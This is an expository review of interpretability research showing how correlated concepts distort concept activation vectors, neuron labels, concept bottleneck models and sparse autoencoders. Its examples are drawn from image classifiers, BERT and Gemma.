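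Rane and colleagues tested a comparable confusion in photographs. One of their networks had learned to treat a microscope lens as a sign of melanoma, but its training data contained no timestamps, so the correct importance of timestamps was zero. They pasted timestamps into the audit photographs, raising the correlation between timestamps and lenses from 0.32 to 0.95 across audit sets. Pattern-based CAVs assigned timestamps about 9% of the total importance throughout. The share from ordinary CAVs jumped between 0.5% and 11% from set to set. Neither share rose steadily with the correlation, so something else may have contributed to these false positives.

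### Why "red" also means "not blue"

Within each group of mutually exclusive concepts, such as the three colours, the CAVs often had negative cosine similarities. Nicolson and colleagues explain that an object can have only one colour, so evidence for red is evidence against blue and green. They think the network encodes this relationship, so the CAV for "red" also represents "not blue" and "not green".

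The way they fitted the CAVs would produce the same result in a network that stored the three colours along perpendicular directions. The positive examples for "red" contain only red objects, while a third of the objects in the random images have each colour. Subtracting the averages, as in a difference of means, gives

"red" = 2/3·red − 1/3·blue − 1/3·green

The vector for "blue" has the same form with red and blue exchanged, and the cosine between the two vectors is −0.5. Fisher's discriminant gives the same value. For k equally common and mutually exclusive concepts, the cosine is −1/(k − 1), so the opposition weakens as the number of alternatives grows. Nicolson and colleagues saw this weakening in a larger version of Elements with six colours and five shapes, where the formula gives −0.2 for colours and −0.25 for shapes. They too attribute it to the larger groups of alternatives, and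 they expect such neat opposition to be unlikely in natural images.

The network may still represent the colours as opposites, but a negative cosine doesn't establish that. The negative cosine does affect how to read a low TCAV score. If "red" scores low for "blue squares", red might lower the network's output for that class, or blue might raise it while red has no effect.

### Skin lesions and the choice of negative examples

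A CAV depends as much on its negative examples as on its positive ones, and this became a problem when Nicolson and colleagues added a medical case to the 2025 version of their study. They examined a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, using images from the public ISIC 2019 collection. The medical concepts came from derm7pt, a set of skin photographs with labels such as "regular streaks" and "irregular vascular structures". They also fitted CAVs for rulers, dark corners and dark borders, which were possible confounds.

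The CAVs for the confounds were accurate, although accuracy for dark corners and borders fell in later layers. The medical CAVs were much weaker. The classifiers identified the medical concepts poorly when the negatives were random images, so the researchers tried using images labelled in derm7pt as lacking the concept.

This changed what the CAVs represented. "Regular vascular structures" now had a negative or zero cosine similarity with every other concept except its opposite, "irregular vascular structures" (0.11). This pattern disappeared with random negatives. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the opposites became similar because they shared negative examples. Both vectors start from the same set of lesions, so both point partly away from it.

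The shared direction may have a medical meaning. If the negatives have no vascular structures, a classifier for "regular vascular structures" can succeed by detecting any vascular structures, and so can a classifier for irregular ones. To isolate regularity, the researchers would need to compare regular structures with irregular ones. Kim and colleagues call the result a relative CAV. They fitted one for the texture "striped" using dotted and meshed images as negatives instead of random ones.

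Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither set of medical CAVs can give meaningful TCAV scores, because one set was inaccurate and the other did not appear to represent its labels. The scores still looked plausible with either set of negatives. They were consistent across layers for many concepts, and high for atypical and irregular features in the malignant class, as a dermatologist would expect. This agreement with medical knowledge is weak support, since a CAV for "irregular streaks" could get a high score if it represented anything else that is common in malignant lesions.

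For a confound such as a ruler, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends taking the positive and negative examples from the same class. Comparing melanomas with and without a ruler keeps melanoma out of the CAV. The method needs enough images of both kinds within one class, and it can't isolate a concept that defines the class. Every image of a striped triangle has stripes, for example, so that class has no negative examples for "striped".

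### Location

A concept's position can also confound its CAV. In a convolutional network, an activation contains separate entries for different parts of the image. If all the striped objects in the examples are on the left, the CAV may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues deliberately produced this effect in Elements and detected it by measuring the length of the part of the CAV for each region. For the class "striped triangles on the left", CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left had high TCAV scores, while those for the right often didn't differ significantly from random ones.

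The researchers found a similar bias in the skin photographs, where the CAV for "dark borders" gave most weight to the top of the image. Randomly flipping the examples made the confound CAVs more accurate and gave significant scores in more layers, but the bias barely changed. The "ruler" concept now appeared to make a malignant prediction more likely in one layer and less likely in another, although the two CAVs differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point. The researchers could not tell whether the network relied on rulers.

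### Cosine similarity as a diagnostic

Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing CAVs to check for expected and unexpected associations. The comparison takes little compute and can reveal a problem that isn't visible from accuracy. If the CAVs for "red" and "triangle" point in nearly the same direction, any test of one, including TCAV, also tests the other.

But a high cosine doesn't show where the concepts were mixed. Consider a hypothetical network that stores every colour and shape along its own perpendicular direction. The activation along each direction equals the share of the image's objects with that property, plus a little noise. If all the permitted pairs of colour and shape are equally common, fitting CAVs in this network with the same kinds of probe images gives the following cosines between "red" and "triangle".

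| Dataset | Association in the experiment | Unmixed network, difference of means | Unmixed network, Fisher's discriminant (s = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All combinations | None positive | 0 | 0 |
| Only triangles may be red | Small | 0.82 | 0.24 |
| Red and triangle always together | Nearly as high as for the same concept | 1 | 1 |

The cosine rises across the three datasets even though this network never mixes the concepts. In the second dataset, the cosine depends heavily on the classifier and the noise. Fisher's discriminant gives 0.67 when the noise variance is 0.1. In the third, the examples of both "red" and "triangle" are all images of four red triangles, so the two CAVs would be the same in any network, apart from random variation.

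Nicolson and colleagues attribute the trend to the growing association between red and triangle. They are right, but they changed the training data and the probe data together, so the trend can't show how much the network's representation changed. They also measured how strongly images of triangles activated the "red" CAV, which doesn't require comparing CAVs. In the second and third networks, the triangles activated it more than random images did. However, those triangles were red more often than the objects in random images, so they would have activated the CAV more even if it represented only red.

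The same ambiguity affects photographs. In ResNet-50, the concepts closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Nicolson and colleagues point out that many of their hedge photographs included a path or road, so their choice of examples could explain why "hedge" was close to "sidewalk". The network may also have learned the association from its own training photographs, just as a network could learn to associate beards with neckties from celebrity portraits.

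In Elements, the researchers could separate the two explanations by refitting both CAVs in each trained network with images from the first dataset, which includes red circles and blue triangles. A cosine near zero between the refitted CAVs would suggest that the effect came from the original probe images, while a high cosine would suggest that it came from the network.

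## How the labelling dataset decides what a neuron or concept unit is called

Neuron labelling starts from a unit, either a neuron or an SAE latent, and assigns it a concept, whereas a CAV starts from a concept. The name the researcher chooses depends on what her probe data contains, which of those things are labelled, and which appear together.

### Matching a unit to a label

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, automated this search. They assembled Broden, an image collection with labels for 1,197 concepts, including colours, materials, objects and scenes. Most of the labels mark individual pixels, so the method can compare where in an image a convolutional unit is active with where the concept is:

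1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activations.
2. Find the level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the whole collection, and count anything above it as strong activation.
3. For each label, measure the overlap, which is the area that strong activation and the label share divided by the area that at least one of them covers.
4. Name the unit after the label with the highest overlap, provided that it exceeds 0.04.

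The threshold in the second step is relative to the collection, so every unit has strong activations somewhere, even if the collection contains none of the things that would activate it most. The frequency of a concept also limits its score. If a label covers 5% of all pixels, its overlap with the strongest 0.5% of activations can't exceed about 0.1, even when all of those activations fall on pixels with that label.

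An invented example shows how two labels can tie. A researcher has 100 photographs and counts whole photographs instead of pixels to keep the arithmetic simple. In 25 of them a dog wears a leash, and the other 75 contain neither dogs nor leashes. The unit responds to collars, which nobody has labelled, and activates strongly on the 20 photographs that show one.

| Label | Photographs with it | Of these, strongly activating | Overlap |
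|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Leash | 25 | 20 | 0.80 |
| Grass | 40 | 15 | 0.33 |
| Collar (not in the dataset) | 20 | 20 | would be 1.00 |

"Dog" and "leash" have the same score, and "collar" isn't a candidate label. Suppose a researcher adds ten photographs and keeps the same threshold. If they show dogs off the leash but wearing collars, the score for "dog" rises to 0.86 and the score for "leash" falls to 0.57. If they show leashes on hooks with collars attached, the two scores are reversed. Either way the unit gets a wrong name, and which one it gets depends on the added photographs, since the unit hasn't changed.

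Pixel labels help separate two things that occur together when they are in different parts of the image, such as a dog and a leash trailing away from it. They help less with a collar, which lies on the dog, especially because a unit's activations form a much coarser grid than the pixels.

Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score poorly if its concept is missing from Broden. This probably affected their results. They asked people whether the automatic labels fitted units that other people had already found interpretable. In the last convolutional layer of a scene classifier, people accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of descriptions written by humans. In the first layer, which responds to simple patterns that Broden mostly has no names for, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human descriptions.

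*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) combined the same labels with AND, OR and NOT to get more precise names. The search started from single labels and extended the ten best formulas at each step. Allowing up to ten labels per formula raised the average overlap for units in a scene classifier from 0.059 to 0.099. One unit whose best single label was "bullring" responded to many kinds of sports field. Another got the formula "cradle OR bus OR fire escape". A person had to notice that the images shared vertical rails, because Broden has no label for them.

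Formulas can't break the researcher's tie, because "dog AND leash" and "dog OR leash" describe the same 25 photographs as either label alone.

### One network, two sets of photographs

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured how much the choice of probe data matters. They explained the same network, a ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, once using ADE20k (19,733 images) and once using Pascal (10,103 images). Both datasets are parts of Broden.

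The simplest of their three methods predicts the network's output from the concepts labelled in each image, while favouring short lists of concepts. With ADE20k, the main concepts for "hockey arena" included grandstand, goal and ice rink, while with Pascal they were plaything and road. "Dog" was among the top concepts for "corn field" with Pascal but not with ADE20k.

The researchers then applied Network Dissection to 123 units. For 60 of them, the labels from the two datasets were very different, not counting near-synonyms such as "plant" and "potted plant". One unit was labelled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other. Units that respond to both concepts don't seem to explain most of the disagreements, because the label from one dataset usually scored below the 0.04 cutoff in the other.

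CAVs for the same concept also differed between datasets. For 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the ADE20k and Pascal vectors was below 0.1, although both sets of vectors detected their concepts well. Some of this difference may be noise, since two CAVs fitted to separate samples of one dataset would not match perfectly either. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect the main cause is that the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images (about 1,200) and 0.5% of ADE20k images (about 100).

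Because the network stayed the same, the disagreements must come from the probe data. They don't show which explanation is correct, although "road" is an unlikely reason to recognise a hockey arena. The concepts in an explanation can also be harder to detect than the class they explain. A different explanation method explained "bathroom" with toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder for a linear classifier to detect than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues think such explanations may therefore reflect correlation rather than what the network uses to decide. This is a useful warning but not proof, since a network could combine several weak clues into a reliable decision.

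They advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class, limiting an explanation to 32 concepts, and choosing probe data that resembles the network's training data. The last recommendation has a drawback when concepts co-occur, because the probe data will then contain the same co-occurrences as the training data. Matched data is a sensible basis for a provisional name because it shows what activates the unit in normal use, but testing that name requires unusual combinations of concepts that matched data lacks.

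### A neuron with three meanings

Language models have the same problem. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, named neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early language model, by reading the sentences that activated them most. For neuron 221, these sentences differed between collections of text. In online questions, they were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Someone who had read only one collection could have confidently given the neuron a name that didn't fit the other two.

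To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without saying whether the sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. Sets from random directions in activation space had patterns 82% of the time, about as often as those from neurons. Across the four collections in the study, neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each.

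Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how the sentences are arranged in activation space. Each collection occupies its own region, so the sentences farthest along a direction differ from one collection to the next. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences at the edge of a region tend to resemble each other whichever direction the researcher chose. Similarly, the northernmost towns in Italy are mostly German-speaking and those in France are mostly near the sea, but "north" means neither. Annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since some annotators found patterns much more readily than others.

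Some directions in BERT do have a stable meaning. The researchers divided each neuron's activations into five bands and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from one band to the next. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, but most of the relationships held in only some collections.

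Neurons in image classifiers may be less arbitrary than those in BERT. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of a layer, making each new unit a mixture of the old ones, the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. However, they counted matches with labels, whereas the BERT study counted patterns that people noticed.

Varied probe data helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons which promote a particular next word should be less prone to this illusion, and the top-activating prompts it used came from at least two parts of a diverse text collection. It notes that the illusion could still arise if a neuron reaches its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

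### Asking people to name units in bird photographs

SAEs are meant to produce units that are easier to name than neurons. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) asked people to name two latents of an SAE trained on photographs of birds. Participants saw five top-activating photographs for each latent, each divided into 16 squares marked with low, medium or high activation. They wrote down what the latent responded to, then predicted its activation in each square of ten new photographs, half top-activating and half random.

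Most participants recognised one latent as "branches" and the other as "water". A few were less certain, including one who thought the branches latent responded to the area around the bird's body and so might relate to the bird's habitat or size. The researchers excluded five of the original 21 participants because their descriptions were missing or too vague, leaving 16, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it was.

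Participants differed more when they used their descriptions to predict activations. Their predictions correlated with the true activations at an average of 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with a standard deviation of 0.31 among participants for water. A language model working from captions of the squares reached 0.66 and 0.88. People can agree on the word "water" but disagree on whether a calm blue surface should count as much as ripples, which some participants specifically mentioned.

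The squares probably made naming easier. Water often appears with ducks, and branches with perching birds, so whole photographs would leave it unclear whether a latent responded to the bird or its surroundings. Two latents are too few to judge SAEs in general, but Chiaburu and colleagues also ran the automatic version on 27 combinations of SAE, image network and dataset. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. They point out that low scores may be partly due to poor captions rather than to the latents.

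### What lower activations add

Top-activating examples don't show whether a unit responds to one concept or to two that occur together. The researcher's 2,000 photographs from earlier include 700 of a dog on a leash, 300 of a dog without one and 50 of a leash without a dog. If a unit's activation is 0.5 for a dog plus 0.5 for a leash, its strongest examples are all leashed dogs. If she counts only those photographs as strongly activating, "leash" has an overlap of 700/750, or 0.93, and "dog" has 700/1,000, or 0.70. She will name the unit "leash", although it responds equally to both.

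A unit that responded only to a dog and a leash together would have the same top examples and the same scores as one that also responded at half strength to either alone. The 350 photographs that show a dog without a leash or a leash without a dog would distinguish the two units.

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, showed the value of looking beyond the top examples, using drawings of squares, ovals and hearts. In about 60% of the training images, position matched shape, with squares on the left. The six images with the highest output for "square" were all large squares, and their positions gave no hint of this correlation. Of six images sampled near the point where that output changed sign, three were other shapes on the left. This is a small sample, but it revealed an association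 that the top examples did not show, even though the association had not reduced the network's accuracy.

Lower activations also matter to the network. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, switched off the units of a ResNet-50 one at a time and measured the effect on its accuracy and error for each image. On average, the 100 images that activated a unit most, out of 50,000, accounted for only 1.5% of the unit's total effect, and the top tenth of images accounted for 31%. One unit responded most strongly to snow and skiing and less strongly to dogs, but the older naming methods identified only the snow.

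Their alternative describes a unit as a weighted mixture of concepts:

activation ≈ w₁·P(dog) + w₂·P(leash) + …

P(dog) is the probability that the image contains a dog. It comes from either labels or SigLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. The method fits the weights to the whole range of activations and keeps at most ten concepts. It would recover weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for the researcher's mixed unit, for the same reason that regressing on both labels removes the leash from a "dog" direction.

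Oikarinen and Weng then tested how well each kind of explanation predicted activations on new images. The table gives the average correlation for units in a late layer of ResNet-50. MILAN generates a free-form description of the 15 images that activate a unit most, while CLIP-Dissect uses an image-and-text model to choose the best-matching concept from a list.

| Explanation | Correlation with true activation |
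|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 |
| Weighted mixture, from labels | 0.29 |
| Weighted mixture, from SigLIP | 0.38 |

The advantage persisted when they used a different model to make the predictions. But when they replaced a unit's activations with those predicted by the best mixtures, the average score was only 0.07, so most of what these units contribute remains unexplained. A score of 1 means the network behaves as before, and 0 means the predictions do no better than the unit's average activation.

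Describing a unit as a weighted mixture of concepts still depends on the labelling dataset. If every dog in it wears a leash and no leash appears without a dog, weights of 1 and 0 on "dog" and "leash" fit as well as 0.5 and 0.5, and the preference for short explanations will lead to a single concept. The effect of an unlabelled concept, such as a collar, will also be credited to "dog" and "leash". SigLIP removes the need for labels, but it may have learned the same co-occurrences and overestimate the chance of a leash whenever it detects a dog.

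### Networks trained to predict named concepts

A concept bottleneck model attaches the names during training instead of afterwards. Its first part predicts concepts such as "white feathers" and "white head" from the image. Its second part uses only those predictions to choose a class, such as "dove". An expert can therefore read the concepts as an explanation and correct one to see how the answer changes.

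But training rewards the first part for predicting the label correctly, whatever evidence it uses. If white heads and white feathers usually occur together, it can predict a white head from white feathers. *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models* (Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher, 2023) tested for such proxies in three kinds of image.

The first dataset contained 11,788 bird photographs with 112 labelled attributes. For each pair of attributes, the researchers compared the model's accuracy on photographs that had both or neither with its accuracy on photographs that had exactly one. The more strongly two attributes were correlated, the worse the model did on photographs with only one of them. In one example, the model still made three confident predictions about a bird's bill after the researchers erased the bill, and two of the three stayed confident after they erased the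 whole head.

German traffic signs were harder to test because many concepts never appear separately, and only 18 of 903 pairs had enough examples. Among those pairs, the digits 1 and 2 were the most strongly correlated, at 0.64. Erasing the 1 from a sign barely changed the prediction for either digit, while erasing the 2 changed both, which suggests that the model used the 2 as a proxy for the 1. The accuracy comparison suggested the opposite, because predictions of the 2 were less accurate on signs that had only one of the digits. Heidemann and colleagues suggest that other correlated features may also have influenced the predictions.

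A controlled test used generated scenes containing two to four of six 3D shapes, and varied how often a torus (a ring) appeared with an icosphere (a ball with flat faces) in the training data. On test images in which the shapes were uncorrelated, accuracy for the torus was unaffected, but accuracy for the icosphere dropped once the correlation in training reached about 0.9. With less training data, the drop began at lower correlations. It did not show up on a test set with the same correlation as the training data.

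The researchers also trained models on every pair of shapes with a perfect correlation. The table gives accuracy on uncorrelated images for three of these pairs.

| Perfectly correlated pair | First shape | Second shape | Worst accuracy among the other shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torus and icosphere | 99.5% | 43.1% | Sphere, 82.3% |
| Cube and sphere | 66.1% | 78.4% | Cylinder, 97.6% |
| Cube and torus | 44.0% | 100.0% | Cylinder, 77.2% |

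Sometimes the model learned one shape and used it as a proxy for the other, and sometimes it learned neither properly. The torus was probably robust because it looks distinctive. The model could also learn a shape outside the pair less well. Heidemann and colleagues think that cubes and cylinders share features, so a model that fails to learn cubes has fewer features to draw on when it learns cylinders.

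Training a separate model for each concept supported this explanation. In the cube-and-torus data, accuracy for cylinders rose by 21 percentage points, while accuracy for cubes stayed the same. A second remedy gave more weight to the error on training images that contained only one shape of the pair:

| Shape | Correlation with its partner | Accuracy without weighting | Accuracy with weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
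| Icosphere | 0.88 | 93.4% | 97.0% |
| Cube | 0.89 | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Icosphere | 0.94 | 71.9% | 80.6% |
| Cube | 0.94 | 75.6% | 83.2% |

Like reweighting for a linear probe, this depends on having some exceptions, so it can't help when the correlation is perfect.

### Predictions from the wrong part of the image

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025) tested whether the models predict a concept from the part of the image that contains it. They masked either that part or a part containing a different concept, then measured how much the prediction changed. If the prediction of "red head" depends on the head, it should change when the head is masked but not when the tail is. In the bird photographs, masking either part had almost the same effect. In COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes, masking the relevant object changed predictions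 by only 5% more than masking an irrelevant one. Masks create unnatural images, which may account for some of the changes, but this doesn't explain why masking the relevant part had so little effect.

Correlation offers one explanation, and Raman and colleagues give a bound on how well a model could do without looking at a concept at all. Suppose it already knows some other concepts, which provide s clues. Each clue is present in at least a share β of images and, when present, gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. Some predictor can then achieve

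error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

With five clues that are each present in half the images and right 95% of the time, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5⁵, or about 8%. The second term assumes the clues appear independently. If they tend to appear together, more images will contain none of them and the error can be larger. The bound shows that such a predictor exists, but not that training will find it.

However, correlation can't be the whole explanation. In a further experiment, the models had to recognise triangles and squares that appeared independently of each other, and the researchers could still reverse at least 40% of predictions by changing only irrelevant pixels. Because they didn't limit the size of the changes, the experiment shows that irrelevant pixels can affect the models, but not how often this happens in ordinary images. Larger networks were generally more vulnerable.

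The variety of combinations in training also mattered. With four shapes per image, the predictions became insensitive to the other shapes only after the model had trained on about 75% of the possible combinations. Models trained on half of them got 25% of concept predictions wrong. More images of the same combinations would probably not have helped, since the models already made perfect predictions on those combinations.

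Raman and colleagues tried several remedies, including the weighting method from the 3D-shape study. It made predictions about birds less sensitive to masking irrelevant parts of the image, but it reduced accuracy and didn't make them more sensitive to masking the relevant part. This is consistent with the method's earlier gains, because those came from data with a single correlated pair, whereas the bird attributes are correlated in many ways. Adversarial training didn't solve the problem either. Pruning, which removes the smallest weights, helped only in small models with few concepts. Models that used an image-and-text model in place of human concept labels hardly responded to masking any part of the image.

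They suggest using annotations of where each concept is, so that the model can predict each concept from its region alone. This would keep a bird's wings from influencing a prediction about its bill, but it couldn't separate two concepts in the same place, such as the bill's colour and its shape.

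## Sparse autoencoders trained on correlated features

Probes, neuron names and concept bottleneck models all rely on labelled examples, in which concepts can co-occur by coincidence. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) avoids this source of error because it learns its directions without labels, and people name its latents only afterwards. But it still learns from activations, so if dogs and leashes often appear together in the inputs, a latent that blends them can reconstruct the activations more accurately than a latent for dogs alone.

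### The equations

An SAE has an encoder, which converts an activation a into a list of latent values z, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from z:

z = ReLU( W_enc·(a − b_dec) + b_enc )

â = W_dec·z + b_dec

Each latent has two directions: a row of W_enc, along which it reads the activation, and a column of W_dec, which it adds to the reconstruction â. The biases b_enc and b_dec are constants, and b_dec contributes equally to every reconstruction. In the original design, training minimises

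loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ·(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero, and λ sets its strength. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of nonzero latents. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latent values for each input, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per input across a batch.

Researchers hope that each activation is a sum of a few feature directions, so that an SAE can reconstruct it from few latents by assigning each feature its own latent. But the training loss measures only reconstruction accuracy and sparsity, so whether its minimum lies at the true features depends on which features occur together and how many latents are available.

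### One latent for two features

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, started with an SAE that has one latent and two features to represent. In terms of the dog example, suppose that 30% of inputs contain a dog without a leash, 10% contain a dog on a leash, and the rest contain neither. The dog direction u and the leash direction v are perpendicular and have length 1. The latent reads and writes along a single direction of length 1, xu + yv, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. Its average error is

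error = 0.5 − (0.4x² + 0.2xy + 0.1y²)

The bracketed term is largest when (x, y) is the top eigenvector of the second-moment matrix [[0.4, 0.1], [0.1, 0.1]]. The diagonal entries are the frequencies of dogs and leashes, and each off-diagonal entry is the frequency of the two together. The best latent is therefore about 0.96u + 0.29v.

| Latent | Error on a dog without a leash | Error on a leashed dog | Average error |
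|---|---|---|---|
| Dog only | 0 | 1 | 0.100 |
| 0.96 dog + 0.29 leash | 0.08 | 0.45 | 0.070 |

The mixed latent is slightly worse for the common case and much better for the rare one, so the average error falls by 30%. If we swap the two percentages, so that most dogs wear a leash, the best latent is 0.76u + 0.65v. Chanin and colleagues plotted the loss for both cases and found that it was lowest at a mixture, with or without a sparsity penalty. They call this mixing "feature hedging".

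The bias changes the result in a useful way. Without it, even unrelated features would mix, because they sometimes occur together by chance. When Chanin and colleagues trained a one-latent SAE with a bias on two independent features, the latent represented only the first. The decoder bias had taken on 0.2 of the second feature, which was its average level. With the average accounted for, a latent gains from including the leash only if leashes are more or less common than usual when it is active. If the latent activates at a constant strength whenever a dog is present, its best decoder direction is

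u + [P(leash given dog) − P(leash given no dog)]·v

This is the same difference of class means as in the toy model of a probe. The dogs are unlabelled, but the latent's activity serves as the label, so the direction picks up a leash component in the same way.

The formula gives the right sign in all four cases for which Chanin and colleagues trained autoencoders. It slightly understates the mixing in the hierarchical case, because a latent that includes some of the leash feature also activates more strongly when a leash is present.

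| Relation between features | P(second given first) | P(second without first) | Formula | Trained latent | Does a sparsity penalty help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | Clean | Not needed |
| Hierarchical (second only with first) | 0.2 | 0 | +0.2 | About +0.25 | No |
| Positive correlation | 0.2 | 0.1 | +0.1 | Positive mixing | Yes, if strong enough |
| Negative correlation | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative mixing | No |

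A sparsity penalty discourages mixing only when mixing makes the latent activate more often. A "dog" latent that mixes in some of the leash feature also activates on a leash without a dog, which adds to the penalty. In the third case, a strong penalty removed the mixing. In the hierarchical case, a leash never appears without a dog, so the mixed latent activates no more often than the clean one. A negative leash component can't make the latent activate more often either.

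Correlation alone didn't cause mixing in these experiments. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE a second latent, it recovered both features perfectly, whether they were positively or negatively correlated, even with a weak sparsity penalty. They argue that SAEs for language models almost certainly have fewer latents than the model has features, since even very wide SAEs seem to miss some.

### Measuring the mixing in Gemma

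Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, added 64 latents to each and continued training. If an old latent had picked up part of a feature because the SAE had too few latents, it should lose that part once the feature has its own latent, and its decoder direction should shift. They measured how far the old decoder directions moved along those of the new latents, compared with a copy trained on the same text without the new latents. They then subtracted the movement along 64 random directions.

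They tested widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. The movement was by far the largest at 4,096 latents and below. It fell as the SAEs got wider but never reached zero. In a separate test, they added one latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent responded to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The old latent that lost the most along this direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly for linking stylesheets.

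The trend with width is good evidence for the explanation. The failure to reach zero is weaker evidence, because random directions may be too lenient a baseline. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and the new latents and any change in the old ones probably both lie along the high-variance directions, whether or not hedging occurs. Text with deliberately set correlations allows a more direct test.

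### Feature absorption

If hedging comes from a shortage of latents, widening the SAE should reduce it, but widening also makes feature absorption worse. In feature absorption, a latent for a general feature fails to activate on some examples of that feature because a more specific latent activates instead. For example, a latent for American cities might activate on most of them but not on New York or Detroit, which have their own latents.

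The dog example shows why. An SAE with two latents can rebuild every activation perfectly by representing dogs and leashes separately. It can also do so with one latent that writes u and another that writes the joint direction (u + v)/√2, provided that the first switches off when a leash is present. A leashed dog then activates one latent instead of two, which reduces its total latent activity from 2 to 1.41 and the average penalty from 0.50λ to 0.44λ.

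The first latent now writes a clean dog direction but misses every leashed dog. Its strongest examples would not reveal the gap.

| | Feature hedging | Feature absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Source in the loss | Reconstruction error | Sparsity |
| Relation between features | Any correlation | One occurs only with the other |
| Latents | Too few for both features | One for each feature |
| Effect on the general latent | Reads and writes part of the other feature | Writes the right direction but fails to activate on some examples |
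| As the SAE gets wider | Less severe | More severe |

Sparsity can also favour dropping the specific latents. Zhang, Yuan and Jiao (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for this outcome, in which one shared direction replaces a whole family of features, such as a "fruit" direction for apple, banana and pear. They calculate when it lowers the loss, given a fixed cost λ for each active latent. Suppose that k members of the family are active together and that each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Using the shared latent alone saves (k − 1)λ and adds kα² to the error, so it is cheaper when

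λ > α²·k/(k − 1)

The threshold is 2α² for two fruits and approaches α² as the number of fruits grows. The more often members of a family occur together in large groups, the weaker the sparsity pressure needed to merge them.

### The trade-off in matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs, named after nested Russian dolls, are a response to absorption. The first few latents have to rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the full SAE. The loss adds up the losses of all these groups:

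loss = Σ β_m·( ‖a − â_m‖² + λ·sparsity_m )

Here â_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and β_m is that group's weight, which is 1 in the standard version. If a "dog" latent in the innermost group did not fire on leashed dogs, no other latent in that group could make up for it, so the error would rise, which discourages absorption. But the innermost group is in effect a very narrow SAE, the kind in which hedging is most severe.

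When features form a hierarchy, hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some. Chanin and colleagues therefore adjusted the weights until the two effects cancelled. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, an inner weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect result, although they had started training from the correct solution. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three, and the general latent still had some hedging for the most common feature and some absorption for the rarest.

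On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs with five nested groups and gave each group a fixed multiple of the next larger group's weight. A multiple of about 0.75 did better than a standard SAE or a standard matryoshka SAE on three measures, including how well a single latent detects a labelled concept. But higher multiples scored better on a test that bears directly on correlated concepts. The test trains a probe on data in which two properties, such as profession and gender, always occur together, so that the probe confuses them. It then checks whether removing a few latents corrects the probe. Chanin and colleagues could not fully explain why higher multiples did better on this test.

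### Too few active latents

Even an SAE with one latent per feature can mix correlated features if too few latents may be active at once. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) demonstrated this with five perpendicular features, each present in 40% of inputs, so that an average input contained two. One feature was correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with five latents, an average of two active at a time, learned the features exactly. When training started from this correct solution but with the average lowered to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the feature correlated with them. The sign of the component matched the sign of the correlation. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents did not mix them.

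They also proved that the correct solution is not even a local minimum when the limit is too low. Suppose the "dog" latent is active and a leash is present, but the limit excludes the "leash" latent. Tilting the "dog" latent slightly towards the leash reduces the error on that input in proportion to the tilt. On other inputs the tilt raises the error, but only in proportion to its square, so a small enough tilt always lowers the total error.

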